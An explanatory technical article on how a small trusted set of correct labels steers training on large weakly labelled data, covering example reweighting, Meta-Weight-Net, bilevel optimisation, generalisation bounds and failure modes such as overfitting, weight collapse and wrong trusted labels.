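# When the trusted labels used to correct weak supervision are too few, wrong or tampered with

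## How does a small trusted set steer training on a large weakly labelled one?

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the object they show or answers marked right or wrong. Careful labels are expensive, so developers often train on cheaper ones from crowdworkers, the text around an image on a web page, hand-written rules or another model. Researchers call these weak labels, the practice weak supervision, and the person or program that produces the labels the weak supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model as the weak supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, took its predictions on new examples as weak labels, and trained a much larger model, called the strong model, on those predictions. The small model stood in for people who may one day have to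 supervise systems more capable than themselves.

A large network can memorise wrong labels along with right ones, which makes it less accurate on new examples. One common remedy is to use a trusted set, a much smaller collection whose labels the developer assumes to be correct, usually because experts supplied them. (Papers also call this a clean, gold, meta, base or validation set, and call an expert's label a gold label when it counts as the truth.) The trusted set is too small to train on alone, so the developer uses it to decide how far to believe each weak label.

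In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) used a small trusted set to decide how much each example in a larger, corrupted set counted in training. They took CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, corrupted 40 per cent of the labels at random, and kept 1,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set. A network trained on the trusted images alone reached 46.6 per cent accuracy on the test images, and one trained on the corrupted set without reweighting reached 68.0 per cent. Reweighting raised accuracy to 86.9 per cent.

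That last number makes the method look better than it is, because random weights, which use no trusted images, gave 86.1 per cent. A second experiment is better evidence that the trusted images helped. Every wrong label in it named the same "background" class, and the trusted set held only ten images per class. Random weights gave 69.5 per cent, and weights based on the trusted set gave 86.7. Ordinary training, stopped early and then continued briefly on the same hundred trusted images, came close at 85.2. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes, where the weighting method reached 59.3 and the simpler one 55.2.

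### Two nested problems

Reweighting means giving each example a weight that sets how much it counts in training. Methods that predate the trusted set based the weight on the example's loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction misses the label. Some gave high-loss examples less weight, because a high loss suggests a wrong label when labels are noisy, while others gave them more, because it suggests a rare and valuable example when some classes are rare. Ren and colleagues argued that the training data alone can't settle which approach is right, and that the problem is ill-defined without a sample of correct data.

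Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on weak example $i$, and $f_j^v(\theta)$ for its loss on trusted example $j$. There are $N$ weak examples and $M$ trusted ones, with $M$ far smaller than $N$. For any choice of weights $w_i \ge 0$, training finds the parameters

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^N w_i f_i(\theta),$$

and the best weights are those whose trained model does best on the trusted set:

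$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M f_j^v(\theta^*(w)).$$

The quantity in the second line is the trusted-set objective, which papers call the meta-objective or outer objective. Bilevel optimisation means choosing one set of quantities by how well a model trained with them does on a second objective. The developer never tells the algorithm which weak labels are wrong, so it learns about them only through the trusted-set loss.

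*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data, one optimal weight for an example is the ratio of its frequency in the trusted data to its frequency in the weak data. Applied to wrong labels, this gives every wrong label a weight of zero and every right label a weight of 1 divided by the weak supervisor's accuracy on that kind of input. A right label therefore gets a weight of about 1.7 where the weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, and about 3.3 where it is right 30 per cent of the time. The result requires every kind of trusted example to occur somewhere in the weak data. If the weak supervisor is always wrong on some kind of input, there are no right labels to weight up, so reweighting cannot help there however good the trusted set is.

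Weak supervisors rarely err at random. Burns and colleagues note that their small models' mistakes depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than labels flipped by chance. Errors that recur on a recognisable kind of input are called systematic errors, and they do not average out with more labels.

### One update, step by step

Solving the nested problem exactly would mean training the model to completion for every candidate set of weights. Ren and colleagues replaced this with a short look-ahead inside each step of ordinary training. At step $t$, the algorithm draws a batch of $n$ weak examples and a batch of $m$ trusted ones. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $f_i$ at the current parameters $\theta_t$. It points in the direction in which the loss on example $i$ rises fastest, so training moves the parameters against it.

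First comes a trial step. The algorithm gives each weak example a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$ and writes down where the model would land:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i g_i,$$

with $\alpha$ the step size. All the $\epsilon_i$ are zero, so the trial step goes nowhere. Its use is that one can now ask how the landing point would shift if a particular $\epsilon_i$ grew a little.

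Next the algorithm computes the trusted-set loss at the landing point, $L(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j f_j^v(\hat\theta(\epsilon))$, and differentiates it with respect to each provisional weight. Let $G$ be the average gradient of the trusted examples. A small increase in $\epsilon_i$ moves the parameters by $-\alpha g_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \epsilon_i}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = G^\top(-\alpha g_i) = -\alpha\, G^\top g_i.$$

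To lower the trusted-set loss, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to $G^\top g_i$. It sets any negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one across the batch. Then it goes back to $\theta_t$ and takes the real step with these weights.

A weakly labelled example gains weight when its gradient points the same way as the average trusted gradient $G$, because a step that improves the model on that example then also improves it on the trusted set. It loses weight when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The trusted labels affect the example weights only through $G$.

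For an ordinary layered network, Ren and colleagues break the product $G^\top g_i$ down further, into one term for each trusted example at each layer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the trusted and weak examples' inputs to that layer by the similarity of their error signals passing back through it. A trusted photograph of a truck therefore mainly affects the weights of weak examples that the network represents in a similar way. Those weights rise if the weak labels agree with the trusted one and fall if they don't.

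Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove something close to this for very wide networks and two classes. Early in training, similarity to a trusted example raises a weak example's weight if their labels match and lowers it if they differ. If examples of the same class always look alike to the network and examples of different classes never do, correctly labelled examples end up with weight one and wrongly labelled ones with weight zero, at least until the trusted-set loss has nearly vanished. This condition is strong, but the paper also relaxes it somewhat and checks the relaxed version on real images.

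The one-step look-ahead is an approximation. Assuming the training loss has a single well-defined minimum, Ivanova and Ablin derive the exact gradient for the full nested problem as $-g_i^\top H^{-1} G$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. Alignment still determines which weights rise, but $H^{-1}$ rescales the directions before they are compared, and the one-step method omits this rescaling. Even so, Ren and colleagues estimate that the one-step method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

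### From free weights to a learned curve

In the 2018 method every example has a weight of its own, which the algorithm works out afresh each time the example turns up in a batch. Nothing carries over. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, kept the nested problem and changed what the trusted set controls. Their weights come from a second, very small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It takes a single number, the example's current loss, and returns a weight between zero and one:

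$$w_i = V(f_i(\theta); \Theta).$$

The trusted set now trains $\Theta$, the roughly 300 parameters of this little network. The order of operations is the same, except that the trial step uses the current weights and so does move the model. With $\beta$ as the step size for $\Theta$, the update is

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(G^\top g_i\right)\frac{\partial V(f_i;\Theta)}{\partial \Theta},$$

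where $G$ is the trusted gradient after the trial step. The alignment term is back, but it no longer sets the weight of one example. It pushes a curve up or down at the loss value where that example sits, and every other example with a similar loss moves too.

This also resolves the old disagreement over whether high-loss examples should get more weight or less, since the trusted set can determine the shape of the curve. Shu and colleagues found that the curve sloped downwards when they corrupted labels and upwards when they made classes rare. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million shop photographs labelled from sellers' descriptions, 7,000 trusted images produced a curve that rose and then fell, giving moderately hard examples more weight than the hardest. Accuracy there was 73.7 per cent, against 68.9 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent random corruption and 1,000 trusted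 images, they report 89.3 per cent, against 86.9 for the free weights; on CIFAR-100 the figures are 67.7 and 60.8. They attribute the gain to steadier weights. When they followed ten wrongly labelled images through training, the weights from the curve settled while the free weights kept fluctuating.

The curve must give two examples with the same loss the same weight, even if one label is right and the other wrong. This hardly matters for random errors, which are hard for a network to fit, so their loss stays high for a long time. But the strong model can learn a systematic error as a pattern. The loss on the mislabelled examples then falls, and a downward-sloping curve gives them the high weight meant for good examples. Free weights could in principle still reduce their influence, provided the trusted set contains similar examples with the right label.

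Research on these methods continues, and much of it concerns how much computation they need. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, describe both methods as instances of one bilevel formulation that differentiate through a single training step, and consider the computation this requires a major drawback. Practitioners have been slower to adopt these methods. Ivanova and Ablin wrote in 2023 that people seldom use data reweighting.

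### What a wrong trusted label does to the signal

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, point out that if some trusted labels are wrong, only $G$ changes in the update above, while the gradients of the weak examples stay the same.

Take a logistic model, which gives an input $x$ the probability $p$ of belonging to class 1. Its gradient on an example with label $y$ is $(p-y)x$. At $p = 0.5$, where an untrained model starts, the gradient is $-0.5x$ if the label is 1 and $+0.5x$ if the label is 0. Flipping the label reverses the gradient exactly. Now let the trusted set hold $m$ examples that are alike, with the same $x$ and the same true label, and let $k$ of them carry the wrong label. Write $g$ for the gradient of a correctly labelled one. The average is

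$$G = \frac{(m-k)\,g - k\,g}{m} = \left(1 - \frac{2k}{m}\right) g.$$

If one in ten trusted labels is wrong, the signal keeps 80 per cent of its strength. At three in ten it keeps 40 per cent, and at five in ten it keeps none. At six in ten the signal reverses, and the algorithm starts to reward wrong weak labels.

Because the weights in a batch must sum to one, weakening the signal for one kind of input shifts weight to the others. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, with no features in common, and ten trusted examples of each. All the trusted labels for A are right, and $k$ of those for B are wrong. The weak batch has one correctly labelled and one wrongly labelled example of each kind. The free-weight rule gives the weights below, with the wrongly labelled A example getting zero for every $k$ shown.

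| Wrong trusted labels for B ($k$ of 10) | Factor $1-2k/m$ | Weight of right A label | Weight of right B label | Weight of wrong B label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |

When six of the ten trusted labels for B are wrong, the trusted set as a whole is still 70 per cent correct, but wrong labels for B get more weight than correct ones. The weighting depends on the share of wrong labels among trusted examples of the same kind, which an average over the whole set can hide.

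The factor holds for two classes and an undecided model. With ten classes, and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the same calculation gives $1 - \frac{10k}{9m}$, a smaller reduction. Wrong trusted labels have more effect when the model is confident. If the model gives the true label probability $p$, the average trusted gradient is $-(1-p-k/m)\,x$, which changes sign once the share of wrong labels exceeds $1-p$. When $p$ is 0.9, one wrong trusted label cancels nine right ones, because each right label contributes little gradient.

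### What the method takes for granted

Trusted labels can do more than set weights. Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, train a second network to rewrite the weak labels and judge it by the same loss on the trusted set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use the trusted examples to estimate how often the weak supervisor mistakes each class for each of the others, and build those error rates into the training loss.

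All of these methods assume that the trusted set is large enough, correct and free of tampering. Size matters because $G$ is an average over a handful of examples, and a model can overfit them. A label that is wrong by accident is a mislabel, and the calculation above shows the effect that a cluster of mislabels can have. A poisoned example is one whose label or input someone has deliberately altered to change what the model learns, and an adversary can put such examples where they do the most harm. The share of the trusted set that is neither mislabelled nor poisoned is its purity. Experiments usually set purity to 100 per cent by construction, because the researchers add the errors themselves and corrupt only the weak labels. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still listed the effect of the trusted set's quality and bias among the things that theory does not yet fully explain.

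## When and why does correction overfit a small trusted set?

Even when every trusted label is right, a small trusted set differs by chance from the inputs the model will later receive. The algorithm chooses the weights to lower the loss on that set, so some of what it learns applies only to those examples. The trusted-set loss can then keep falling while the loss on new examples stops improving or gets worse. This is ordinary overfitting, except that the weights overfit the trusted examples. The model never trains on those examples directly, but it trains with weights fitted to them.

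Under the alignment rule, a small trusted set can raise the weight of a wrong label by chance. Let $a_j$ be the product of a weak example's gradient with that of trusted example $j$, so that the weak example's weight rises if the average of the $a_j$ is positive and falls if it is negative. Suppose the weak label is wrong and $a_j$ has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the trusted examples that could have been collected, so the weight should fall. The average over $m$ trusted examples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$. If that average is roughly normal, it is positive 38 per cent of the time with ten trusted examples, 16 per cent with a hundred and less than 0.1 per cent with a thousand. Only trusted examples that resemble the weak one have much effect on its weight, so the number that matters is usually well below the size of the whole set.

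The trusted set stays the same throughout training, so a wrong sign that arises by chance recurs at update after update, and its effects accumulate. One wrong sign would do little harm if the next update used new trusted examples.

### How the gap grows with repeated use

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, bound how fast such accidents can accumulate. Their algorithm gives each weak example a weight and trains the model for a fixed number of steps (the inner steps). It then differentiates the trusted-set loss through those steps, updates the example weights once, and restarts the model from scratch. It makes $T$ weight updates in total. The bound applies to the gap between the loss on the $m$ trusted examples and the true loss, which is the average loss on new examples from the same source.

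The argument uses a property called uniform stability. Suppose the algorithm is run on two trusted sets that differ in only one example, with the same weak data. It is $\beta$-uniformly stable if the expected difference between the two resulting models' losses on any example is always at most $\beta$. Replacing one trusted example with a new one makes the old example unseen. The gap in loss between seen and unseen examples, averaged over all the trusted sets the developer might have drawn, is therefore the average effect of such a replacement, which is at most $\beta$.

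It remains to find $\beta$. At each update the algorithm draws a trusted example at random, so the replaced example turns up with probability $1/m$. Until it does, the two runs are identical. Once it has, they differ slightly, and later updates can widen the difference. Bao and colleagues keep this growth in check by requiring the step size at update $t$ to be no larger than $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Let $b$ be the range of the loss, $L$ a limit on how fast the loss can change as the weights change, and $\gamma$ a limit on how fast its slope can change. Then, provided that $c \le b/(2L^2)$,

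$$\beta = \frac{2cL^2}{m}\left[\frac{1}{k}\left(\left(\frac{bT}{2cL^2}\right)^{k}-1\right)+1\right], \qquad k = \frac{c\gamma(1-1/m)}{c\gamma(1-1/m)+1}.$$

For large $T$, this term grows roughly as $T^k/m$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k = 0.5$, holding the term steady through a hundredfold rise in the number of updates requires ten times as many trusted labels. At $k = 0.9$, it requires about 63 times as many. Larger weight steps push $k$ towards 1, as does a loss whose slope changes sharply with the weights.

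Longer training between weight updates also raises the bound, because each weight then has more influence on the final model. In the worst case, $L$ grows exponentially with the number of inner steps. It stops growing if the training loss is strongly convex (curves upwards in every direction), but the losses of deep networks are not convex.

### Choosing among candidates instead

An older way to use a trusted set is to draw up $T$ candidate settings in advance, train a model with each, and keep the one with the lowest trusted-set loss. For this procedure Bao and colleagues prove that the average gap is at most

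$$b\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{2m}}.$$

The trusted set now has far less influence, because the developer uses it only to choose one candidate from a list made without it. Increasing the list from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles $\log T$, so doubling the number of trusted labels is enough to keep this bound the same.

The table gives values for both bounds as fractions of the loss's full range. The values for learned weights use $k = 0.5$ and the largest step size the theorem allows, so the bound simplifies to $b(2\sqrt{T}-1)/m$.

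| Trusted examples ($m$) | Updates or candidates ($T$) | Bound for learned weights | Bound for the best of $T$ candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.152 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.048 |

With few updates, the bound for learned weights is the tighter of the two. It also shrinks faster as trusted labels are added, at a rate of $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt{m}$. With many updates, it becomes much looser. At 10,000 updates and 200 trusted examples, it allows a gap almost as large as the maximum possible loss, which is effectively no guarantee. Such a run won't necessarily overfit, because both bounds are upper limits and the real gap may be far smaller.

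A small gap between the loss on trusted examples and the loss on new ones does not mean the model is good, since both losses may be high. This is the usual problem with choosing from a list of candidates. A list of random weightings avoids overfitting largely because it will almost never contain a good one. Bao and colleagues show that with $T$ random candidates for $d$ quantities, the expected excess over the lowest achievable trusted-set loss is at most proportional to $T^{-1/d}$. With 2,000 weights, 10,000 random candidates lower that bound by less than half a per cent compared with a single candidate, and halving it would take $2^{2000}$ candidates.

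Both bounds also apply to an average over all the trusted sets the developer might have drawn. Sets that overstate the model's performance can cancel out sets that understate it, so the bounds don't limit how much results vary from one set to another. They also assume that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. If experts labelled only the inputs they found easy, neither bound covers the hard ones.

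### Methods that do not restart the model

Restarting the model's training after every weight update takes a lot of computation, so the methods of Ren and colleagues and of Shu and colleagues continue from the partly trained model instead. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2022) derives stability bounds for such algorithms. When neither loss is convex and the algorithm alternates single updates to the model and the outer variables (here the weights), the bound again has the form $T^k/m$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. As the number of model updates per weight update rises, $k$ moves closer to 1.

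They also give a bound that holds with high probability for a single trusted set, which is what a developer has. Up to constants, it is $\beta \log m + 1/\sqrt{m}$. The second term comes from chance in which examples are drawn, so making fewer or smaller weight updates does not reduce it. With 200 trusted examples, this term is about 0.07 before multiplying by the constants, which are larger than one.

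Ding and colleagues argue that the earlier proof by Bao and colleagues is flawed because it treats the trained model as independent of the weights. The objection does not seem to apply to the theorem as stated, because $L$ and $\gamma$ there describe the loss as a function of the weights after the model has trained with them, which already includes the dependence. Both derivations also give the same form of dependence on $T$ and $m$. Researchers still use this approach. For example, in *Meta Additive Model*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim a guarantee based on uniform stability for a method that learns its weighting function from a small clean set.

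### Two hundred trusted digits

Bao and colleagues looked for this overfitting in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They took 2,000 training images and, with probability one half, replaced each label with a wrong one chosen at random. Another 200 images with correct labels formed the trusted set, and 1,000 more formed the test set. The model was a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Each training image had its own weight, so the algorithm had to set 2,000 weights using 200 trusted labels.

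With many inner steps and many weight updates, the trusted-set loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With very few of either, the loss was high on both sets because the weights had not yet learned enough. From 64 inner steps upward, the gap between test loss and trusted-set loss widened as the number of steps increased. Lowering the model's learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1 delayed overfitting until 1,024 inner steps. The theory also predicts this delay, since a smaller learning rate gives the weights less influence at each step. These results are averages over five runs, or three for the lower learning rate. The method overfitted even though the researchers had used a separate set of 200 labelled images to tune the learning rates.

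For comparison, Bao and colleagues also picked the best of many random weightings. This did not overfit, but its trusted-set loss stayed clearly higher than that of the learned weights, which they suggest is why its test loss was relatively poor. The difference was larger in a second task, which involved learning the roughly 200,000 parameters of a layer that extracts features from images of written characters. Trying 10,000 random candidates there did not clearly reduce the trusted-set loss. The ranking reversed in a toy problem with only four quantities to choose, ten training examples and two trusted ones. Both methods fitted the trusted examples about equally well, but the gradient method did worse on test data. With so few quantities to set, random search can find good values, so the trusted set's extra influence under the gradient method only increases the risk of overfitting.

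The MNIST experiment clearly shows that correction can overfit an error-free trusted set, but it is weaker support for the exact form of the bound. The theorem requires weight steps that shrink as $1/t$, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge differs from practice. The weights were also learned from the same 200 trusted images throughout, so the experiment tests how the gap depends on the amount of training but not on $m$.

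### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

The failure that Ivanova and Ablin describe can occur with a trusted set of any size, because it comes from learning the weights and the model at the same time. In the method they study, each weak example keeps its own weight throughout training, and the weights sum to one. After each small step of the model, the algorithm multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on how well the example aligns with the trusted gradient, and then rescales:

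$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\lambda a_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\lambda a_j}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the alignment of weak example $i$ with the average trusted gradient, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights learn.

Small differences in alignment compound because the factors multiply. Suppose two correctly labelled examples start with equal weights and have alignments of 1.0 and 0.9, with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the alignments stay constant, then after 1,000 updates the first example has about 22,000 times the weight of the second, although the two are almost equally useful. If the model retrained fully after each change of weights, it would soon learn what it could from the first example, and that example's advantage would shrink. When the weights change much faster than the model, the advantage shrinks too late to prevent the large gap in weights.

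Ivanova and Ablin analyse the two extremes. If the model learns much faster than the weights, the joint procedure follows the exact solution of the nested problem, but slowly. If the weights learn much faster, they settle before the model has changed much, and the model then trains on whatever examples still have weight. To count these examples, Ivanova and Ablin hold the model fixed. If the second derivatives of the loss are the same for every example, only the examples with the highest alignment keep any weight, which means a single example unless there is a tie. In the general case, the weights can stop changing only when all the examples that still have weight are equally well aligned. This sets one condition for each of those examples, and a model with $p$ parameters generally can't satisfy more than $p$ conditions. So if the weights settle, at most $p$ examples keep a non-zero weight.

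This last limit matters less for modern networks. Ivanova and Ablin have in mind models with far fewer parameters than training examples, but a deep network often has more parameters than examples, and a limit of $p$ then excludes nothing. Their analysis also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex and that the steps are infinitesimally small. For the case of fast weights, it further assumes that the weights settle when the model is held fixed, but some of their simulations oscillated instead. The compounding doesn't depend on these assumptions, but there is no theorem about where it ends for deep networks.

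A small regression problem shows how timing causes the damage. The 500 training points came equally from two clusters, each with its own linear relation between input and output, while all 100 trusted points came from the first cluster. The best weighting ignores the second cluster and treats the points in the first roughly equally. Solving the nested problem exactly gave nearly this weighting. Learning the weights and model together left only a few points with any weight, and the fitted line was further from the truth. Between about 1,000 and 5,000 iterations, the weights were good because they had rejected the wrong cluster and were still spread over many points. A model trained from scratch with those weights would have done well, but the actual model lagged behind, and the weights had collapsed by the time it caught up. This experiment used a different weight update, without the multiplication,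 and the collapse still happened.

Their next experiment used a linear classifier and 8,000 MNIST digits, 90 per cent of them with wrong labels. The outcome depended on the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's. When the ratio was very low, the weights had hardly changed after 12,000 iterations, and accuracy was around 10 per cent, no better than guessing. For ratios between 0.1 and 100, the weights concentrated on the correctly labelled images, and accuracy came close to that of the same classifier trained on the 800 correct labels alone. Above that range the weights collapsed, in the extreme case onto a single image, and accuracy fell. It stayed higher than it would have been for a model trained only on that image, because the classifier had learned something before the collapse.

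Ivanova and Ablin conclude that only a very narrow range of learning rates is both fast and accurate. A developer who can accept slower training can choose from a wider range. Results were good across a thousandfold range of ratios, although training at the bottom of it took about 1,000 times as long as at the top. Slower weight learning requires more weight updates, which worsens Bao and colleagues' bound, but the smaller steps also reduce $k$, which partly offsets this.

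The collapse requires weights that persist from one update to the next. Ren and colleagues' method computes each weight anew for every batch, so changes to the weights can't compound. Shu and colleagues' learned curve does persist, but it gives the same weight to examples with the same loss.

### When the trusted set stops giving a signal

The weights can also fail late in training, even after being correct earlier. Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze a method that gives every weak example a persistent weight between zero and one, and they prove that training passes through three phases.

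In the first phase, called the early phase, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of wrongly labelled examples fall to zero. This happens sooner when there are more trusted examples and when the network separates the classes more clearly. In the second, the filtering phase, the weights of wrongly labelled examples stay at zero while the model's predictions on the trusted set approach the trusted labels. Once those predictions are nearly exact, the third phase begins, and the theorem no longer guarantees that wrongly labelled examples keep zero weight.

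The reason lies in the formula for the weight update. Let $r_i$ be the residual of weak example $i$, meaning the model's prediction minus the label, and $r_j^v$ the residual of trusted example $j$. Let $S$ be the similarity between two inputs as the network represents them. Then, apart from a constant and an error term,

$$\text{change in } w_i \;\propto\; r_i \sum_{j=1}^m S(x_i, x_j^v)\, r_j^v.$$

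For example, an input whose true class is −1 might have the weak label +1, while a similar trusted example is correctly labelled −1. At the start the model predicts zero for everything, so the residuals are −1 and +1, their product is −1, and the weak label's weight falls quickly. Later the model has learned the class and predicts −0.99 for both inputs. The residual on the wrong label has grown to −1.99, but the residual on the trusted example has shrunk to 0.01, so their product is about −0.02. The signal against the wrong label is now about fifty times weaker.

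The error term, which comes from the finite step size and the finite width of the network, does not vanish. Once the signal is smaller than this error, the weights can drift either way. The part due to width shrinks only as the fourth root of the width, so making it ten times smaller takes a network ten thousand times wider. Zhang and colleagues' condition for failure sums the trusted residuals, which suggests that a larger trusted set keeps the signal above the error for longer. However, the condition omits constants, which may also depend on $m$.

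Besides the very wide network, two classes and clear separation between classes mentioned earlier, the proof requires the network to be fully connected, with smooth activation functions and a final layer that starts at zero. It also requires a squared loss and a step size for the weights that grows as the model's step size shrinks. The main argument guarantees filtering only until the model has fitted its first trusted example. To extend the guarantee until the model has fitted all of them, Zhang and colleagues add an assumption about the signs of the remaining residuals.

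The theorem shows only that protection lapses, not whether the weights of wrong labels then rise. In an experiment with two classes of MNIST digits, they rose slowly, drifting slightly away from zero late in training. Even a slight drift can matter, because a large network can eventually fit any example that has some weight, however small. Zhang and colleagues cite Runtian Zhai and co-authors, who showed that many reweighting schemes may end up no better than ordinary training if the network is large enough and every weight settles above zero. Wrong labels therefore need weights of exactly zero, or training has to stop before the network fits them.

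Other methods may handle a weak signal worse. The 2018 method of Ren and colleagues rescales the weights in each batch to sum to one. A very weak signal therefore produces weights as large as a strong one, and any error in the signal affects training without being scaled down.

This late failure differs from the overfitting that Bao and colleagues observed. The trusted-set loss can be low because the model has become good at the task in general, but the signal fades anyway. A model fits the difficult trusted examples last, so if the set contains mostly easy inputs, the signal will fade while the model still has much to learn about the hard ones.

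### How much accuracy is lost, and how much of that is due to size?

The same paper gives the clearest figures for late decline. Zhang and colleagues ran Meta-Weight-Net, the learned-curve method of Shu and colleagues, with 2,000 trusted images and recorded test accuracy at the best epoch and the last (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They corrupted the weak labels either at random or by swapping related classes, such as labelling trucks as cars. The last column gives the paper's figures for ordinary training on the same kinds of weak labels, without a trusted set.

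| Weak labels | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong at random | 91.2 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% wrong at random | 85.6 | 74.5 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% swapped with related classes | 88.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% wrong at random | 67.5 | 63.0 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% wrong at random | 58.2 | 46.5 | 42.5 |
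| CIFAR-100, 40% swapped with related classes | 53.4 | 45.3 | 42.7 |

Accuracy dropped by 4.5 to 11.7 points from the best epoch to the last. At the last epoch, the method was less accurate than ordinary training in all three CIFAR-10 cases but more accurate on CIFAR-100. That comparison is fair only if the ordinary-training figures also come from the last epoch. To get the best-epoch results, a developer would have to know when to stop training, and judging that reliably requires correct labels that weren't used to set the weights.

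These losses are large, but their cause is unclear. The trusted signal may have faded, or the losses may come from the learned curve's tendency to give high weight to wrong labels that the network has memorised, which is unrelated to the size of the trusted set. The table also can't show whether more trusted images would have helped, because their number was 2,000 throughout.

Bao and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set, $m$, but only for the procedure that picks the best of several candidate weightings. Using the corrupted MNIST digits, they tried ten sizes between 10 and 1,000, with 1,000 random weightings to choose from and five random seeds for each size. The average gap between test loss and trusted-set loss was roughly linear in $1/\sqrt{m}$, as their bound implies. These results should not be applied to learned weights, because the theory gives those a different dependence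 on $m$ and the trusted set influences them far more.

A small trusted set can be enough. Ren and colleagues' method worked with ten trusted images per class when every wrong label named the same background class. Wrong labels that all take the same form are easier to detect than varied ones, because a trusted image that contradicts one of them is evidence against the rest too. The method also discards its weights after each batch, so it has less opportunity to fit them to the hundred trusted images than it would with persistent weights, like the 2,000 in the MNIST experiment. How many trusted labels are enough therefore depends on how much freedom the weights have and how long they are trained.

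Average accuracy can hide how much results vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues report spreads of 0.1 to 0.5 points for their own methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but none for Meta-Weight-Net, so the table above doesn't show how much its late decline varies between runs. Repeating a run with a new random seed may also understate the variation. A new seed changes the network's starting weights and the order of the batches, but unless the researchers also draw a new trusted set each time, every run is affected by whatever is unusual about the same few images.

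## What does regularising the trusted-set objective fix, and what can it not fix?

Regularisation restricts a learning algorithm so that it cannot fit every chance pattern in its data. In the trusted-set objective, it limits how far a few trusted examples can move the weights, which makes it a natural remedy when the set is correct but small. When trusted labels are missing or wrong, how much it helps depends on what the weights default to when they cannot follow the trusted set closely.

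### Penalties on the weights and on the model

Bao and colleagues add a penalty at each level of the nested problem. They write the weight of example $i$ as $w_i = \sigma(z_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The algorithm then learns the $z_i$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M f_j^v(\theta^*(z)) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

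$$\theta^*(z) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(z_i) f_i(\theta) + \frac{\nu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so each penalty grows with the sum of the squared parameters. The constant $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty on the weight parameters, and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty on the model's own parameters.

Let $s_i$ be the rate at which the trusted-set loss falls as $w_i$ rises, and $\alpha$ the step size. One gradient step on the first line is

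$$z_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha\mu)\,z_i + \alpha\, s_i\,\sigma'(z_i).$$

Each update shrinks the old value of $z_i$ slightly before adding the new signal. A chance error that recurs at every update therefore stops accumulating once the shrinkage balances it, at $\mu z_i = s_i\sigma'(z_i)$. The penalty also lowers the exponent $k$ on the number of weight updates in the stability bound.

The penalty on the model instead limits how much influence the weights have. It shrinks the parameters at every training step, so less of a weight's effect on an early step remains in the finished model. With a learning rate of 0.3 and $\nu = 0.01$, this shrinkage alone reduces the effect of the first of 512 steps to about a fifth of its original size. The bound falls because $L$ and $\gamma$, which limit how sharply the loss responds to the weights, both become smaller.

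Bao and colleagues tested the penalties on the corrupted MNIST digits, with 512 inner steps, and on their task of learning features for written characters, with 256. Either penalty alone usually reduced overfitting, and strengthening it lowered the test loss up to a point. Neither penalty was better on both tasks. Using both together was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone. Bao and colleagues suggest that once one penalty has dealt with the overfitting, the other only makes the trusted set harder to fit. Too strong a penalty could also make training unstable, as $\nu = 0.1$ did in one experiment.

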